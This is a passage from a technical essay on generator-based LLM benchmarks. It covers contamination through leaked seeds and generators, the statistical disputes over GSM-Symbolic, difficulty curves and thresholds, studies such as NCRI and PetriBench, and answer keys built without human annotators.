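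A fresh seed protects only against leaked questions, because the new questions still come from the same templates and generator. Eisner acknowledges this limit for EnigmaForge, whose code is public. A laboratory that trained on the generator could overfit to its puzzles even though no test question had leaked.

A new seed can still repeat leaked questions if the generator can produce only a few distinct ones. A sum of *K* products, each of two digits from 2 to 9, has 8^(2*K*) ordered forms, which is only 4,096 at *K* = 2 but about 10¹⁸ at *K* = 10.

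Suppose an evaluator publishes 500 random questions at *K* = 2 and later draws 500 more with new seeds. On average, about 57 of the new questions will be exact copies of published ones. If reordered versions also count as repeats, such as 5 × 2 + 3 × 8 for 8 × 3 + 2 × 5, more than half of the new questions will be repeats, because there are only 666 different sums when order is ignored. At *K* = 10, exact repeats practically never happen. Memorised answers can therefore raise scores at the easy levels even when every seed is new, and evaluators should report how many distinct questions each level has.

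### What happened when researchers changed the numbers

In 2024 several teams used new versions of old questions to look for contamination. They reasoned that a model that scored well on published problems but worse on new ones of the same kind had probably memorised some of the answers.

Srivastava and colleagues rewrote 2,060 of the 5,000 problems in MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, as small programs. One original problem is to find the probability that the two E's in a random arrangement of SIXTEEN are not next to each other. The answer is 5/7. The program for this problem generates a string of 6 to 16 letters with two E's, and the answer for *n* letters is (*n* − 2)/*n*. GPT-4 solved the original but only one of three new versions.

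The team counted a problem as solved only if a model got the original and all three new versions right. By this measure, scores fell by 58% to 80% relative to the originals, a drop they called the "reasoning gap". But much of such a gap can come from the scoring rule. A model that has memorised nothing and has a 70% chance of solving any version of any problem would score 70% on the originals and 0.7⁴ = 24% under the stricter rule, a gap of 66%. Real models consistently solve some problems, which makes the effect smaller, but the published gaps still don't measure the share of answers that models had memorised.

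Mistakes in MATH's answer key gave better evidence of memorisation. One problem asks for all solutions of √(3*x* + 6) = *x* + 2, which are −2 and 1, but the key lists only 1. Srivastava and colleagues found models whose answers matched imprecise entries like this one, and the matches disappeared on corrected versions with new numbers. A single match is weak evidence, because a model could also overlook −2 by accident.

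Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) avoided templates in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* because, they argued, changing the numbers covers only a tiny part of the space of possible problems. They paid people to write new problems in the style of GSM8K, a widely used set of school mathematics problems. They kept 1,205 of the 2,108 drafts after checking the answers and matching the size of the numbers to the originals. Annotators asked to pick out the one new problem among five succeeded 21.8% of the time, barely better than the 20% expected from guessing.

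The worst models scored about 8 points lower on the new problems than on GSM8K. Models with larger drops tended to assign a higher probability to the exact text of GSM8K's questions, which suggests they had been trained on those questions. But the strongest models of the time showed almost no drop, and even a small contaminated model, Phi-2, solved more than half of the new problems. Because the team wrote the new problems from scratch, this result covers template leaks as well as question leaks. Writing them took a lot of human work, though, and produced another fixed benchmark.

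### The dispute over GSM-Symbolic

*GSM-Symbolic*, by Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), mostly at Apple, is the best-known study of this kind. The team turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates, filled each with 50 combinations of names and numbers, and tested 25 models on the resulting 5,000 questions. Some of their results are below.

| Model | 100 original questions | 5,000 variants | Change in points |
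|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0% | 79.1% | −7.9 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0% | 82.1% | −5.9 |
| Llama3-8b-instruct | 74.0% | 74.6% | +0.6 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | −0.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | +1.5 |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | −3.3 |

Scores also varied between the 50 sets of variants, by more than 12 points for Gemma2-9b. Mirzadeh and colleagues took this variation and the lower averages as signs that language models match patterns from their training data instead of reasoning.

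The variation is weak evidence for that. A model with a fixed 80% chance of success on each question would have a standard error of 4 points on a set of 100 questions. Across 50 such sets, we would expect luck alone to separate the best and worst scores by about 18 points. *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, a blog post from the machine learning conference ICLR, raises this objection among others.

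The lower averages are harder to judge because there were only 100 original questions. Mirzadeh and colleagues treated each model's original score as exact and tested whether the average of its 50 variant scores differed from it. Nearly all the models they plotted showed a significant difference, but the test ignores the possibility that a model was lucky or unlucky on the originals. The ICLR post treated both scores as uncertain and found a significant drop in only 3 of the 25 models and a rise in one. That approach can miss real drops because it ignores that both sets of questions share the same templates. The post also found some evidence of a general decline when it considered several models together. In a later version of the paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues accepted that their results would not be significant under the post's assumptions, but said that extensive statistical testing would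 add little to their main point.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) avoided both problems in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*. They reran 20 of the models and fitted a statistical model that gives each template its own difficulty. The change was significant for 8 of the 20, whereas chance alone would produce about one.

They also found that the variants contain larger numbers than the originals. This was partly a side effect of using templates. Word problems often need whole-number answers, which rules out many combinations of values, so Mirzadeh and colleagues had to widen the ranges to get 50 versions of each problem. In their example template, the original problem has 62 toys, but the variants have between 100 and 500. The ICLR post estimated that, for Phi-3.5-mini, the larger numbers in that template would lower accuracy by 4.5 points through arithmetic slips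 alone. The model's total drop across all templates was 5.9 points. When Długosz and colleagues adjusted for the size of the numbers, four of the eight significant changes disappeared.

For two of the remaining models, Gemma-2-9b and Mathstral-7B, the study found no explanation other than patterns learned from training data. Its results therefore suggest that a few small models from 2024 did somewhat worse on new versions of familiar problems, partly because the new versions were harder. They don't show that language models in general can't reason.

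Mirzadeh and colleagues reported much larger drops when they added an irrelevant remark to each question. In one example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190, but several models subtracted the five small kiwis. GPT-4o's score fell from 94.9% to 63.1%.

*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) repeated this experiment with GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple had not released its questions, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 945 new ones with added remarks, and scores fell much as they had before. GPT-5.5 then kept only the questions whose remarks it judged irrelevant, which left 117. On these, scores fell by 0 to 2 points, too little to distinguish from chance. Both studies tested GPT-4o, so better models can't explain the difference. With 117 questions, a fall of 30 points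 would have been obvious, but a drop of a few points could go unnoticed. The filter may also have removed difficult questions along with ambiguous ones.

Changing the numbers in a question can still help find specific weaknesses. In *The “Question Neighbourhood” Approach for Systematic Evaluation of Code-Generating LLMs*, Honarvar, Rei and Donaldson wrote 60 programming templates, one of which asks for a function that adds up the even numbers between two positions in a list. They gave 22 models many versions of each template and asked for several solutions to every version. The models solved every version of some templates and no version of others, but for many templates they solved only some versions. Repeated attempts help distinguish a model that always fails with certain values from one that occasionally fails with any of them. The models they name, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet,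 are no longer current, so the method is now more useful than the scores.

### Training on the generator

Generators are useful for training as well as testing. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts many problems, a program checks each answer, and training makes the behaviour that led to correct answers more likely. Because the reward comes from checking the answer, nobody has to write worked solutions.

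*REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) released more than 100 generators with matching checkers for both purposes. *RLVE* (2025) followed with 400 training environments. Many cover tasks that ordinary programs already do perfectly, such as sorting a list, because the aim is to teach the model the reasoning involved. *TRON* (2026) extends the approach to questions about images. *Reasoning Core* (2026) also uses generated problems in supervised training, where the model learns from completed answers instead of rewards for its own attempts.

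A developer who trains on one of these libraries and then reports a score on it has a generator leak by design. Deveci and colleagues showed how large the effect can be by training Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, on fresh ArgGYM problems. On 1,440 unseen problems, none generated from a training seed, the model's success rate rose from 20.4% to 53.3%.

Although the model was trained only on levels 1 to 12, its success rate on levels 13 to 15 also rose, from 6.2% to 38.4%. Holding back the hardest levels would therefore not have protected the benchmark. In an earlier experiment, by contrast, Mirzadeh and colleagues trained Phi-3.5 on 10,000 word problems with one extra condition, and it became slightly better at such problems but worse at those with two extra conditions. The two experiments used different models and training methods, so we can't tell which difference explains the contrasting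 results.

Deveci and colleagues also ran the trained model on thirteen benchmarks from outside ArgGYM, where scores changed by −0.8 to +5.4 points. The largest gain was on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, but much of it came from the model finishing more of its answers within the length limit. On questions where both versions of the model finished within the limit, the gain was 1.9 points and could have been due to chance. These results come from one training run on one model, so the exact numbers may not carry over to others.

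Whether such training makes a score misleading depends on what the score is used for. The trained model solved 53.3% of new problems, and someone who needs exactly this kind of argument analysis could rely on that. But the score greatly overstates the model's general reasoning ability. On ArgGYM's fixed set of questions, the trained model scored 52.7%, ahead of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 45.0%, although it has only four billion parameters and its other scores had hardly changed. Developers rarely disclose which generators they trained on, so leaderboard readers often can't tell whether a high score reflects general ability or training on the same kind of question.

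### PARAMETR-Bench and its planned leak test

PARAMETR-Bench (2026) applies seeds to longer scientific work. Its four physics tasks include estimating how fast an imaginary universe is expanding and finding the mass of an unknown particle from simulated detector readings. The model works as an agent that can open files, view images and run Python code over several turns before it answers. The generator also draws the physical constants at random. In the expansion task, the average of the drawn values differs from the real measured value, so a model can't succeed by recalling the textbook number.

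Tasks like these need detailed grading criteria, and the correct values change with every seed. PARAMETR-Bench therefore uses what its developer calls metarubrics, which are criteria with blanks. In one, the model must find a given galaxy's redshift (a measure of how far its light has stretched) to within a given range. The generator fills in the blanks from the records it kept when it created the data. For one galaxy, the finished criterion gives a redshift of 0.02978 and accepts values between 0.02928 and 0.03028. An LLM judge then marks each criterion as passed or failed. This keeps the criteria consistent with the data, but a mistake in the generator will also end up in the criteria.

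The developer set up an experiment to test whether a leak would be detectable. Four seeds and the data they produce are public, while a second group of four is secret. Both groups use the same generator at the same difficulty. If later models train on the public data, they should do better on the public seeds than on the secret ones. The first results date from the end of May 2026, before any model could have trained on the published data, and the developer planned to revisit the question about a year later.

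The main weakness of the experiment is its size. Suppose a model's true success rate is near 60% and a leak adds 5 points. For an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 / 0.05² ≈ 1,500

independent questions. With four tasks and four seeds, each group has 16 task instances.

Each run has about 1,900 pass-or-fail criteria, but the roughly 119 criteria within each instance are not independent. If a model misreads an image early on, every later result that depends on that reading will also be wrong. Statisticians account for this by dividing the number of criteria by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of criteria per instance and ρ is the correlation between them. The correlation here is unknown, so the table shows several possible values.

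| Correlation between criteria (ρ) | Equivalent number of independent questions | Smallest gap with an 80% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,900 | 4 points |
| 0.05 | 276 | 12 points |
| 0.2 | 77 | 22 points |
| 1 | 16 | 48 points |

Even a weak correlation would hide a 5-point gap. The experiment could still detect a model that had memorised most of the public answers, but if it found no gap, a smaller leak would still be quite possible. More seeds would fix this. They cost almost nothing to generate, but running the models on them is expensive for an independent researcher.

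More seeds would not help with the other kinds of leak. PARAMETR-Bench's code is public, so a developer could train on millions of its problems without using any of the eight seeds. Scores on the public and secret seeds would then rise together, so the gap between them would stay at zero. Detecting this kind of training would take problems from outside the generator, such as the school arithmetic problems that Zhang and colleagues paid people to write.

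## The difficulty parameter: from one score to a curve

A new seed changes the questions in a parametric benchmark but not their difficulty. If the best models score 99% on one set of ten-step problems, they will score about 99% on the next. Raising the difficulty parameter can spread the scores out again. An evaluator who tests several settings also gets an accuracy curve, a plot of a model's accuracy against difficulty.

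### Why length restores headroom

Suppose a problem takes *L* steps, and a model gets each step right with probability *r*. If a single mistake spoils the answer, the model's accuracy is

*r*^*L*.

The 50% threshold is the length at which the model solves half the problems. Setting *r*^*L* to 0.5 gives

*L*₅₀ = ln(0.5) / ln(*r*),

which is close to 0.69 divided by the error rate per step. In each row of the following table, the model makes a tenth as many mistakes as in the row above.

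| Reliability per step (*r*) | Accuracy at 10 steps | Accuracy at 100 steps | 50% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 90.4% | 36.6% | 69 steps |
| 0.999 | 99.0% | 90.5% | 693 steps |
| 0.9999 | 99.9% | 99.0% | 6,931 steps |

A fixed test of ten-step problems leaves little room for improvement after the second row. With 500 such problems, the last two models would be 0.9 points apart, just under two standard errors. If the evaluator changed only the number of steps in the generator, from ten to 693, the same models would score 50% and 93%.

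The formula comes from *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025), which also tested the idea by giving models a dictionary that assigned a number to each of a list of five-letter words. On every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, so a one-step test would barely have distinguished them. Over more turns, the larger models kept the total correct for longer, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns.

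Those models had to answer without writing out any reasoning. Models that could reason first could carry out many more steps in a single answer, with GPT-5 reaching more than 2,100 and Claude 4 Sonnet 432. Both are 2025 models, so these figures are out of date, but they show how far apart two strong models can be on a task where each step is trivial.

### When steps are not independent

The formula assumes that *r* is the same at every step, that one mistake doesn't affect the chance of another, and that the model never corrects itself. Self-correction is easy to allow for. A model with *r* = 0.99 that corrects half of its mistakes behaves like one with *r* = 0.995, and its threshold doubles to about 138 steps.

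The other assumptions matter more. In the running-total task, accuracy on individual turns fell as the conversation went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the earlier turns to contain a chosen share of wrong totals. Even with no errors in the history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone caused some of the decline. Accuracy fell further as they added more errors, though models that reasoned before answering were largely unaffected by them. For models that are affected, the curve drops faster than *r*^*L*, and a threshold calculated from short problems will be too high.

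The curve can also underestimate performance on long tasks. Toby Ord suggested that AI agents fail at a constant rate throughout a task. He withdrew the suggestion in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, because agents do better on long tasks than a constant rate predicts, and worse on short ones.

One possible reason is that problems of the same length are not equally hard. If a model has *r* = 0.999 on half of a generator's problems and 0.9 on the other half, it would score 67% at 10 steps. A single *r* fitted to that score would predict 2% at 100 steps, but the true figure is 45%, because the model still solves most of the easier half. Its reliability on each half stays constant throughout the task, but it fails most of the harder problems early, so the ones it is still getting right are mostly the easier ones.

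So a score on short problems is a poor basis for predicting a threshold, and evaluators need to test the long problems themselves.

### How to measure and report a curve

To measure a curve, an evaluator picks several levels, generates a set of instances at each, and fits a smooth line through the results. A common choice is the logistic curve,

accuracy = *c* + (1 − *c*) / (1 + exp(*k*(*d* − *d*₅₀))),

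where *d* is the difficulty, *k* is how steeply accuracy falls, and *c* is the score from guessing. With no guessing, *d*₅₀ is the 50% threshold. On yes-or-no questions *c* is 0.5, so a model at 50% may know nothing, and *d*₅₀ is the point where accuracy passes 75%. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *SPARK*, apply the same idea to 4,500 generated problems. They fit an accuracy curve and place a model's "capability boundary" at the lowest difficulty where the fitted line reaches 50%.

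Suppose a model follows the simple formula exactly, with *r* = 0.99, and is tested on 100 problems at each of six lengths.

| Steps | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 320 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct out of 100 | 90 | 82 | 67 | 45 | 20 | 4 |

A logistic curve fitted to the logarithm of the length puts the threshold at 60 steps, with a 95% interval from 52 to 69. The true value is 69, at the upper end of the interval. A logistic curve is symmetrical and *r*^*L* is not, so the results at 10 and 320 steps pull the fitted curve away from the correct value in the middle. The interval accounts for sampling error but not for the curve's poor fit.

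The remedy is to test more levels near the first estimate. Given 150 problems at each of 40, 60, 80 and 100 steps, the same model would get about 100, 82, 67 and 55 right. A new fit to these results gives a threshold of 68 steps, with an interval from 60 to 76. The shape of the curve hardly matters over such a short range, and each answer is more informative near the threshold.

This approach involves a tradeoff that the LessWrong post *a benchmark is a sensor* describes for benchmarks in general. Questions of similar difficulty measure ability precisely over a narrow range, while questions spread over many difficulties cover a wide range with more noise. An evaluator comparing several models can run all of them on a coarse set of levels, using the same seeds, and then add instances around each model's own threshold. The models can then still be compared question by question on the shared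 levels.

A published curve should list the difficulty levels tested and the number of instances at each. A score near 50% is uncertain by about 14 points either way with 50 instances, and by about 5 with 400. If a model still scores above 50% at the highest level, 320 steps, the result should be reported as "more than 320 steps", because any higher estimate would depend entirely on the assumed shape of the curve.

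The 50% mark is also only a convention. The model in the example solves half of all 69-step problems, but it is 90% reliable only up to 10 steps and 99% reliable only on single-step problems. Someone who wants to run it unattended needs the part of the curve where success rates are high, and the 50% mark gives little guidance there.

### Several generators on one scale

A threshold of 69 additions can't be compared with a threshold of 12 moves in a maze. *nocot-bench* (Nanda, 2026) puts many different tasks on one scale, called NCRI, which measures how much reasoning a language model can do when it has to answer immediately, without writing out any steps. The scale draws on 20 question banks. Most are program-generated, but a few are fixed sets, such as questions from GPQA Diamond.

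Nanda divides the banks into 76 difficulty levels, which he calls rungs. He then fits the Rasch formula, with an allowance for guessing, to the results of all the models at once. This gives every rung a difficulty *b* and every model a single ability θ. The published score is

NCRI = 100 + 14.43 θ,

so 100 corresponds to the average of the 64 rungs that make up the core of the test. Ten points more means that the odds of solving a question, guessing aside, are twice as high on every rung.

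One bank, for instance, gives a starting number and a list of rules such as "if it is bigger than 10, subtract 9; otherwise double it". The easiest rung has two or three rules and a difficulty of 0.34. The hardest of the core rungs has six to eight rules and a difficulty of 4.83. A model with an NCRI of 100 should get about 50% on the easiest rung and 29% on the hardest core rung, where guessing gives 28.6%. A model with an NCRI of 170 should get 99% and 65%. The same two NCRI values also predict scores on sudoku and on finding the cheapest route through a network.

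To extend the scale upwards, Nanda built harder rungs and tested the 35 strongest models on them. He kept a rung only if at least two models did significantly better than the best constant guess. This left 12 of 24 candidates, and only one model had passed each of the others. The rule is sensible because one model's success is weak evidence of how hard a rung is for models in general. But it also removes the rungs that only the leader can solve, so the scale is least informative about how far ahead the leader is.

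New models get a score from the existing difficulties, without refitting the scale, so that adding one model doesn't change the other models' scores. When Nanda refit the scale in September 2026, all the difficulties changed, so scores from before and after that date can't go in the same table. A generator can always supply harder levels, but adding them to an existing scale takes work and can make new results incomparable with older ones.

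The single score also relies on the Rasch formula's strong assumption that if one model is better than another at sudoku, it is better at everything else too. A newer benchmark shows that the accuracy of this assumption can depend on difficulty.

### PetriBench: two controls and three tiers

*PetriBench* (Koussios, Jäger and colleagues, 2026) generates questions about Petri nets, diagrams engineers use to model systems where many things happen at once, such as factories and communication protocols. A net has places that hold tokens, and transitions that take tokens from some places and put tokens in others. For example, a net might have two tokens in place A, none in place B, and one transition that removes one token from A and adds two to B. The transition can fire twice, after which A is empty, B holds four tokens and nothing more can happen.

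The benchmark has six kinds of question, and this small net can illustrate all of them:

- How few firings does it take to get at least three tokens into B? (Two.)
- How many different states can the net reach within three firings, counting the first? (Three.)
- Can the transition ever fire? (Yes.)
- Whatever happens, can it always fire again later? (No.)
- Can the net get stuck? (Yes.)
- Can the number of tokens grow without limit? (No.)

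The real nets are far larger. On the hard tier, nets for the first kind of question average about 218 places and 199 transitions.

Two controls set the difficulty. Causal generation depth sets how much structure determines the answer. For the first kind of question, this depth equals the answer, which is 20 to 50 firings on the easy tier and 140 to 170 on the hard tier. The distractor generation factor sets how much structure the program adds without changing the answer. At 0 it adds none, and at 1 it adds about as much as the structure that determines the answer. Questions about the number of reachable states have no distractor control, because any extra transition that can fire could change the count.

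Each tier has 1,600 questions: 400 on the fewest firings, 400 on reachable states, and 200 on each of the four yes-or-no properties. Guessing gives about 25% overall. The models worked without tools. The table shows some of the results, where "effort" is a setting for how much a model reasons before it answers.

| Model | Effort | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Highest | 96.4% | 90.9% | 77.8% |
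| GPT-5.6 Sol | Medium | 82.7% | 52.5% | 31.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Highest | 92.7% | 83.8% | 71.7% |
| Grok 4.6 | Highest | 95.3% | 80.9% | 56.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | High | 96.8% | 74.5% | 41.3% |

At their best settings, these four models score within about four points of each other on the easy tier. On the hard tier their scores spread over 36 points, and Gemini 3.8 Flash falls from first to last, although its answers were limited to about half the length allowed for the others. A fixed benchmark made of the easy questions would have been close to saturation and would have misidentified the best model for harder work.

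The effort setting matters as much as the choice of model. Raising effort from medium to the highest setting adds 14 points to GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the easy tier and 46 on the hard tier. At medium effort, its score on the hard tier is not far above guessing, so the tier that best separates the strongest models provides little information about weaker ones.

The tiers raise both controls at once, and the average prompt grows from about 2,350 to 8,110 tokens (the word fragments that models read), so we can't tell which change caused the fall in accuracy from easy to hard. To separate the two controls, Koussios and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol at medium effort on a grid of settings, with 50 questions for each combination. Accuracy fell mostly smoothly as either control rose. Gemini 3.8 Flash showed a different pattern on the same grid. Distractors lowered its accuracy far more on questions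 about getting stuck, but had little effect on questions about finding the fewest firings, where causal depth dominated. A single score for each tier would have hidden these contrasts, which the team describes as striking, although small differences mean nothing with only 50 questions per combination.

The models' strengths also varied more from task to task on harder questions. Koussios and colleagues used principal component analysis to find the single underlying score that best accounts for the differences between models across several tasks. That score explained 91.7% of the variance on the easy tier, 87.3% on the medium tier and 78.9% on the hard tier. Part of this drop could be noise. On the hard questions about unlimited growth, 30 of the 36 model settings scored between 46% and 56%, which is what guessing produces, and guesses don't correlate with scores on other tasks.

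But some of the specialisation is clearly real. On the hard tier at highest effort, Grok 4.6 got 74.0% on the fewest-firings questions and 27.0% on reachable states, while GPT-5.6 Sol got 53.2% and 86.2%. With 400 questions of each kind, chance can't explain a reversal that large. A single ability score of the NCRI type could not represent both models correctly.

PetriBench's overall ranking nevertheless agrees closely with that of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, with a rank correlation of 0.94 across the 28 model settings that appear in both. The team takes this as evidence that the benchmark measures broad reasoning ability. But a high correlation is easier to get when the list runs from very weak to very strong models, and this list includes the same models at several effort levels. The correlation doesn't show that PetriBench can put the top few models in the right order.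 It also means that PetriBench's overall ranking adds little to the index, and that the extra information is in the separate tasks and the curves.

### Letting a language model choose the settings

Two controls can be adjusted by hand, but some generators have a dozen. *Automating Benchmark Design* (Dsouza, Vishwakarma et al., 2025) presents BeTaL, in which a language model, the designer, searches for settings that produce a chosen level of difficulty. The user sets a target accuracy for a particular model, such as 50%. The designer reads a description of the controls and proposes values, and the generator produces a small set of problems with them. The model being tested attempts the problems, and the designer receives the score and proposes new values. After ten rounds, the program keeps the settings that came closest to the target.

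The team tried this on three tasks: finding the arithmetic operations that turn one number into another, tracking particles on a board that can move and rotate, and an extension of τ-bench, in which an agent handles airline customers' requests. The target model was OpenAI's o4-mini, and the target accuracies were 25%, 50%, 75% and 90%. With GPT-5 as the designer, accuracy on a larger new set of problems missed the target by an average of 5.3 points for the board task, 9.0 for arithmetic and 13.2 for the airline task.

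Dsouza and colleagues describe this as a two- to fourfold improvement over other methods. The gain was smaller over the simplest of these, a random search that stores good settings. It missed by 8.4, 13.1 and 21.3 points, about one and a half times as much as their method. They ran each experiment only three times, and the uncertainty is large. Their airline figure, for example, is 13.2 plus or minus 10.3 points.

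The misses were also larger on the new problems than during the search. For the board task, GPT-5's best settings came within 0.4 points of the target during the search but missed it by 5.3 on the new problems. We should expect this when picking the best of ten results on small samples, because the best result is partly due to luck. An evaluator should always measure the chosen settings again on fresh seeds.

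Errors of this size barely reduce how informative a test is. A question that a model solves 37% or 63% of the time gives 93% as much Fisher information as one it solves half the time. BeTaL is therefore accurate enough to find the region around a threshold, and an ordinary curve can then locate the threshold more precisely.

If the settings of such a test were chosen so that o4-mini gets 50%, that score only reflects the choice of settings. The informative results are which settings were needed, or how other models do on the same problems. Dsouza and colleagues also tested Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the benchmarks made for o4-mini, and scores generally followed the intended order from hard to easy. This makes it less likely that the search had merely found quirks of o4-mini.

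### When a higher setting is not harder

Everything so far assumes that problems get harder as the parameter grows, which is false for some problems. *BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) nevertheless lists this among the theoretical guarantees of its generators, stating that difficulty "increases monotonically with parameter growth".

The standard counterexample is random 3-SAT. The task is to set variables to true or false so that every condition holds. Each condition names three variables, as in "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". With few conditions, almost any setting works. With very many, contradictions turn up quickly, which makes it easier to show that no solution exists. Computer scientists have known since the early 1990s that the hardest random problems for typical solvers lie in between, at about 4.3 conditions per variable. For 100 variables, 430 conditions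 are usually much harder than 200 or 1,000. A generator that uses the number of conditions as its difficulty parameter would produce a curve that falls and then rises again, with two 50% thresholds or none.

Away from the critical ratio, the answer is also easy to guess. If the question is only whether a solution exists, a model can count the conditions and answer "yes" when there are few and "no" when there are many. Koussios and colleagues checked PetriBench for this kind of shortcut by training a simple statistical model to predict the answers from the number of places, tokens and connections. The statistical model beat trivial guessing by at most 4 points.

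Nanda's rungs have the same problem on a smaller scale. *The NCRI domains*, a guide to the question banks, gives the fitted difficulty of each rung, and some rungs are out of order.

| Task | Setting | Fitted difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic expression | 8 to 12 operations | 3.68 |
| Arithmetic expression | 16 operations | 2.84 |
| Arithmetic expression | 26 operations | 3.21 |
| Made-up grammar | Depth 7 | 1.43 |
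| Made-up grammar | Depth 8 | 1.06 |
| Made-up grammar | Depth 9 | 1.84 |

These rungs have only 12 to 20 questions each, and only the strongest models took most of them, so noise may account for some of the reversals. Some reversals could also be real, because the expressions include remainders. An expression that ends with "the remainder after dividing by 3" has only three possible answers, however many operations come before it.

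Larger problems can even introduce shortcuts. In one NCRI task, the model reads a list of distances between markers on a trail and has to correct the one that is wrong. A longer list is more likely to contain three distances that form a loop and don't add up, so a model that checks only such loops solves a larger share of the problems as the list grows, even though the extra statements should make the task harder. Another task asks for the most common result in a list of sums. Because the generator never repeated a wrong value more than twice, a model could stop at the first value it saw three times. Nanda rebuilt the wrong values for one of the harder rungs to remove this shortcut.

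How hard a problem looks to people is also an unreliable guide to how hard it is for models. NCRI includes short Python programs whose output the model has to predict. The hardest of the original rungs uses programs with a loop and a branch, such as one whose loop runs five times, and has a fitted difficulty of 0.60. A later version counts only the steps that depend on one another when the program runs. Its programs with two such steps look no more complicated, but have a difficulty of 1.90. The contrasting results for GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash suggest that there may be no single correct order of difficulty, since a change that makes a problem much harder for one model may barely affect another.

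Benchmark designers should test whether a parameter reliably makes questions harder before relying on it, as Koussios and colleagues did for PetriBench. They found that several other settings, such as the number of tokens at the start, didn't do so, and they held those fixed at values that gave consistent trends. This is good practice, but PetriBench's curves are smooth partly because they chose controls that produce smooth curves. The curves are therefore not evidence that generated problems get steadily harder in general.

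Even a parameter that controls difficulty well may stop doing so when a model can run code. A model that can write a one-line program can sum a thousand products as easily as ten, so the reliability of each step is practically 1 and the curve is flat. Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues compared scores with and without tools on their hardest problems, which include sudoku and logic puzzles. Without tools, accuracy fell by 16.81% for GPT-5, 28.05% for GPT-5 mini and 47.59% for GPT-5 nano. Smaller models lost more, so tools can hide differences between models as well as between difficulty levels.

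PetriBench would probably change in the same way, because counting the states a net can reach in three firings takes only a short program. Its curves apply to models working without tools. For a model that normally has a Python interpreter, a better difficulty parameter would make the program harder to write, which a longer calculation rarely does.

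## Answer keys without human annotators

An accuracy curve also depends on the answer key. If a tenth of the answers in the key are wrong, a perfect model scores 90%, and a reader can't tell from the curve that the errors are in the key.

Answer keys written by hand contain many mistakes. *A Survey of Optimization Modeling Meets LLMs* (2025) examined the usual test sets for optimisation, in which a model reads a description of a practical situation, such as a factory's production, and must find the best plan. In all but one of these sets, more than 15% of the questions had errors, and in IndustryOR, which contains problems from industry, 54% did. Some stored answers were wrong, and other questions could not be solved as written.

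Repairing such a set by hand can produce new disagreements. *OptiMind* (2025) compared models on two versions of the MAMO-Complex set, which different teams had cleaned. On one version, GPT-5 scored 73% and SIRL-Gurobi32B, a small specialised model, scored 53%. On the other, GPT-5 scored 66% and SIRL-Gurobi32B scored 83%, so which model ranks higher depends on which team's corrections we use.

Generators avoid hand-written keys in three ways. Some choose the answer first and build a question around it. Others write the question first and compute the answer with a solver, a program made for that type of problem. A generator needs no stored answer if a program can check whether the model's answer meets the conditions in the question.

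### Choosing the answer first

The simplest case is an equation. If we choose *x* = 7 and pick the numbers 4 and 5 at random, we can write the problem 4*x* + 5 = 33 and know its answer without anyone having to solve it.

A²utoLPBench does the same with linear programs. Take a bakery that makes bread and cakes. The generator first draws the answer, *x* = (2, 3), which stands for two batches of bread and three cakes. It then draws a table of what each product uses,

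*A* = [[1, 2], [3, 1]].

The first row gives oven time and the second gives flour, so a batch of bread takes 1 hour and 3 kilos, and a cake takes 2 hours and 1 kilo. Finally, the generator draws a value for each resource, λ = (1, 2), meaning 1 per hour of oven time and 2 per kilo of flour.

Multiplication gives the remaining numbers. The limits are the amounts the chosen plan uses, *b* = *Ax* = (8, 9). The profit on each product is the value of the resources in it, *c* = *A*ᵀλ = (7, 4). The question is then how much the bakery can earn at most with 8 hours and 9 kilos if a batch of bread brings in 7 and a cake 4. The answer in the key is 7 × 2 + 4 × 3 = 26.

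No other plan can do better. Each product earns exactly the value of what it uses, so a whole plan earns the value of the resources it uses. The bakery has only 8 hours and 9 kilos, which are worth *b*ᵀλ = 8 × 1 + 9 × 2 = 26. In symbols, for any plan *x*′ within the limits,

*c*ᵀ*x*′ = λᵀ*Ax*′ ≤ λᵀ*b* = 26.

No plan's value can exceed *b*ᵀλ, called the dual value, and the chosen plan reaches it. The proof works for problems of any size as long as no number in λ is negative. As a check, Ren and colleagues also ran an ordinary solver on their 256 published problems, and its answers matched every key.

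Generating a new problem takes about 0.1 seconds of computing and one call to a language model, which writes the story. The median call costs about $0.0015 with DeepSeek-V4 or $0.019 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The largest problems cost about $0.012 and $0.16 respectively, because the text has to list a table of 1,600 numbers. These prices exclude the work of designing and checking the generator.

The published problems come in eight sizes, from 2 variables and 3 constraints to 40 of each. The models answer by writing a short program that calls a solver, so they mainly have to translate the text into code correctly. DeepSeek-V4 solved every problem with up to 10 variables and 12 constraints, about 95% of those from 15 × 15 to 30 × 30, and 8.3% of those at 40 × 40.

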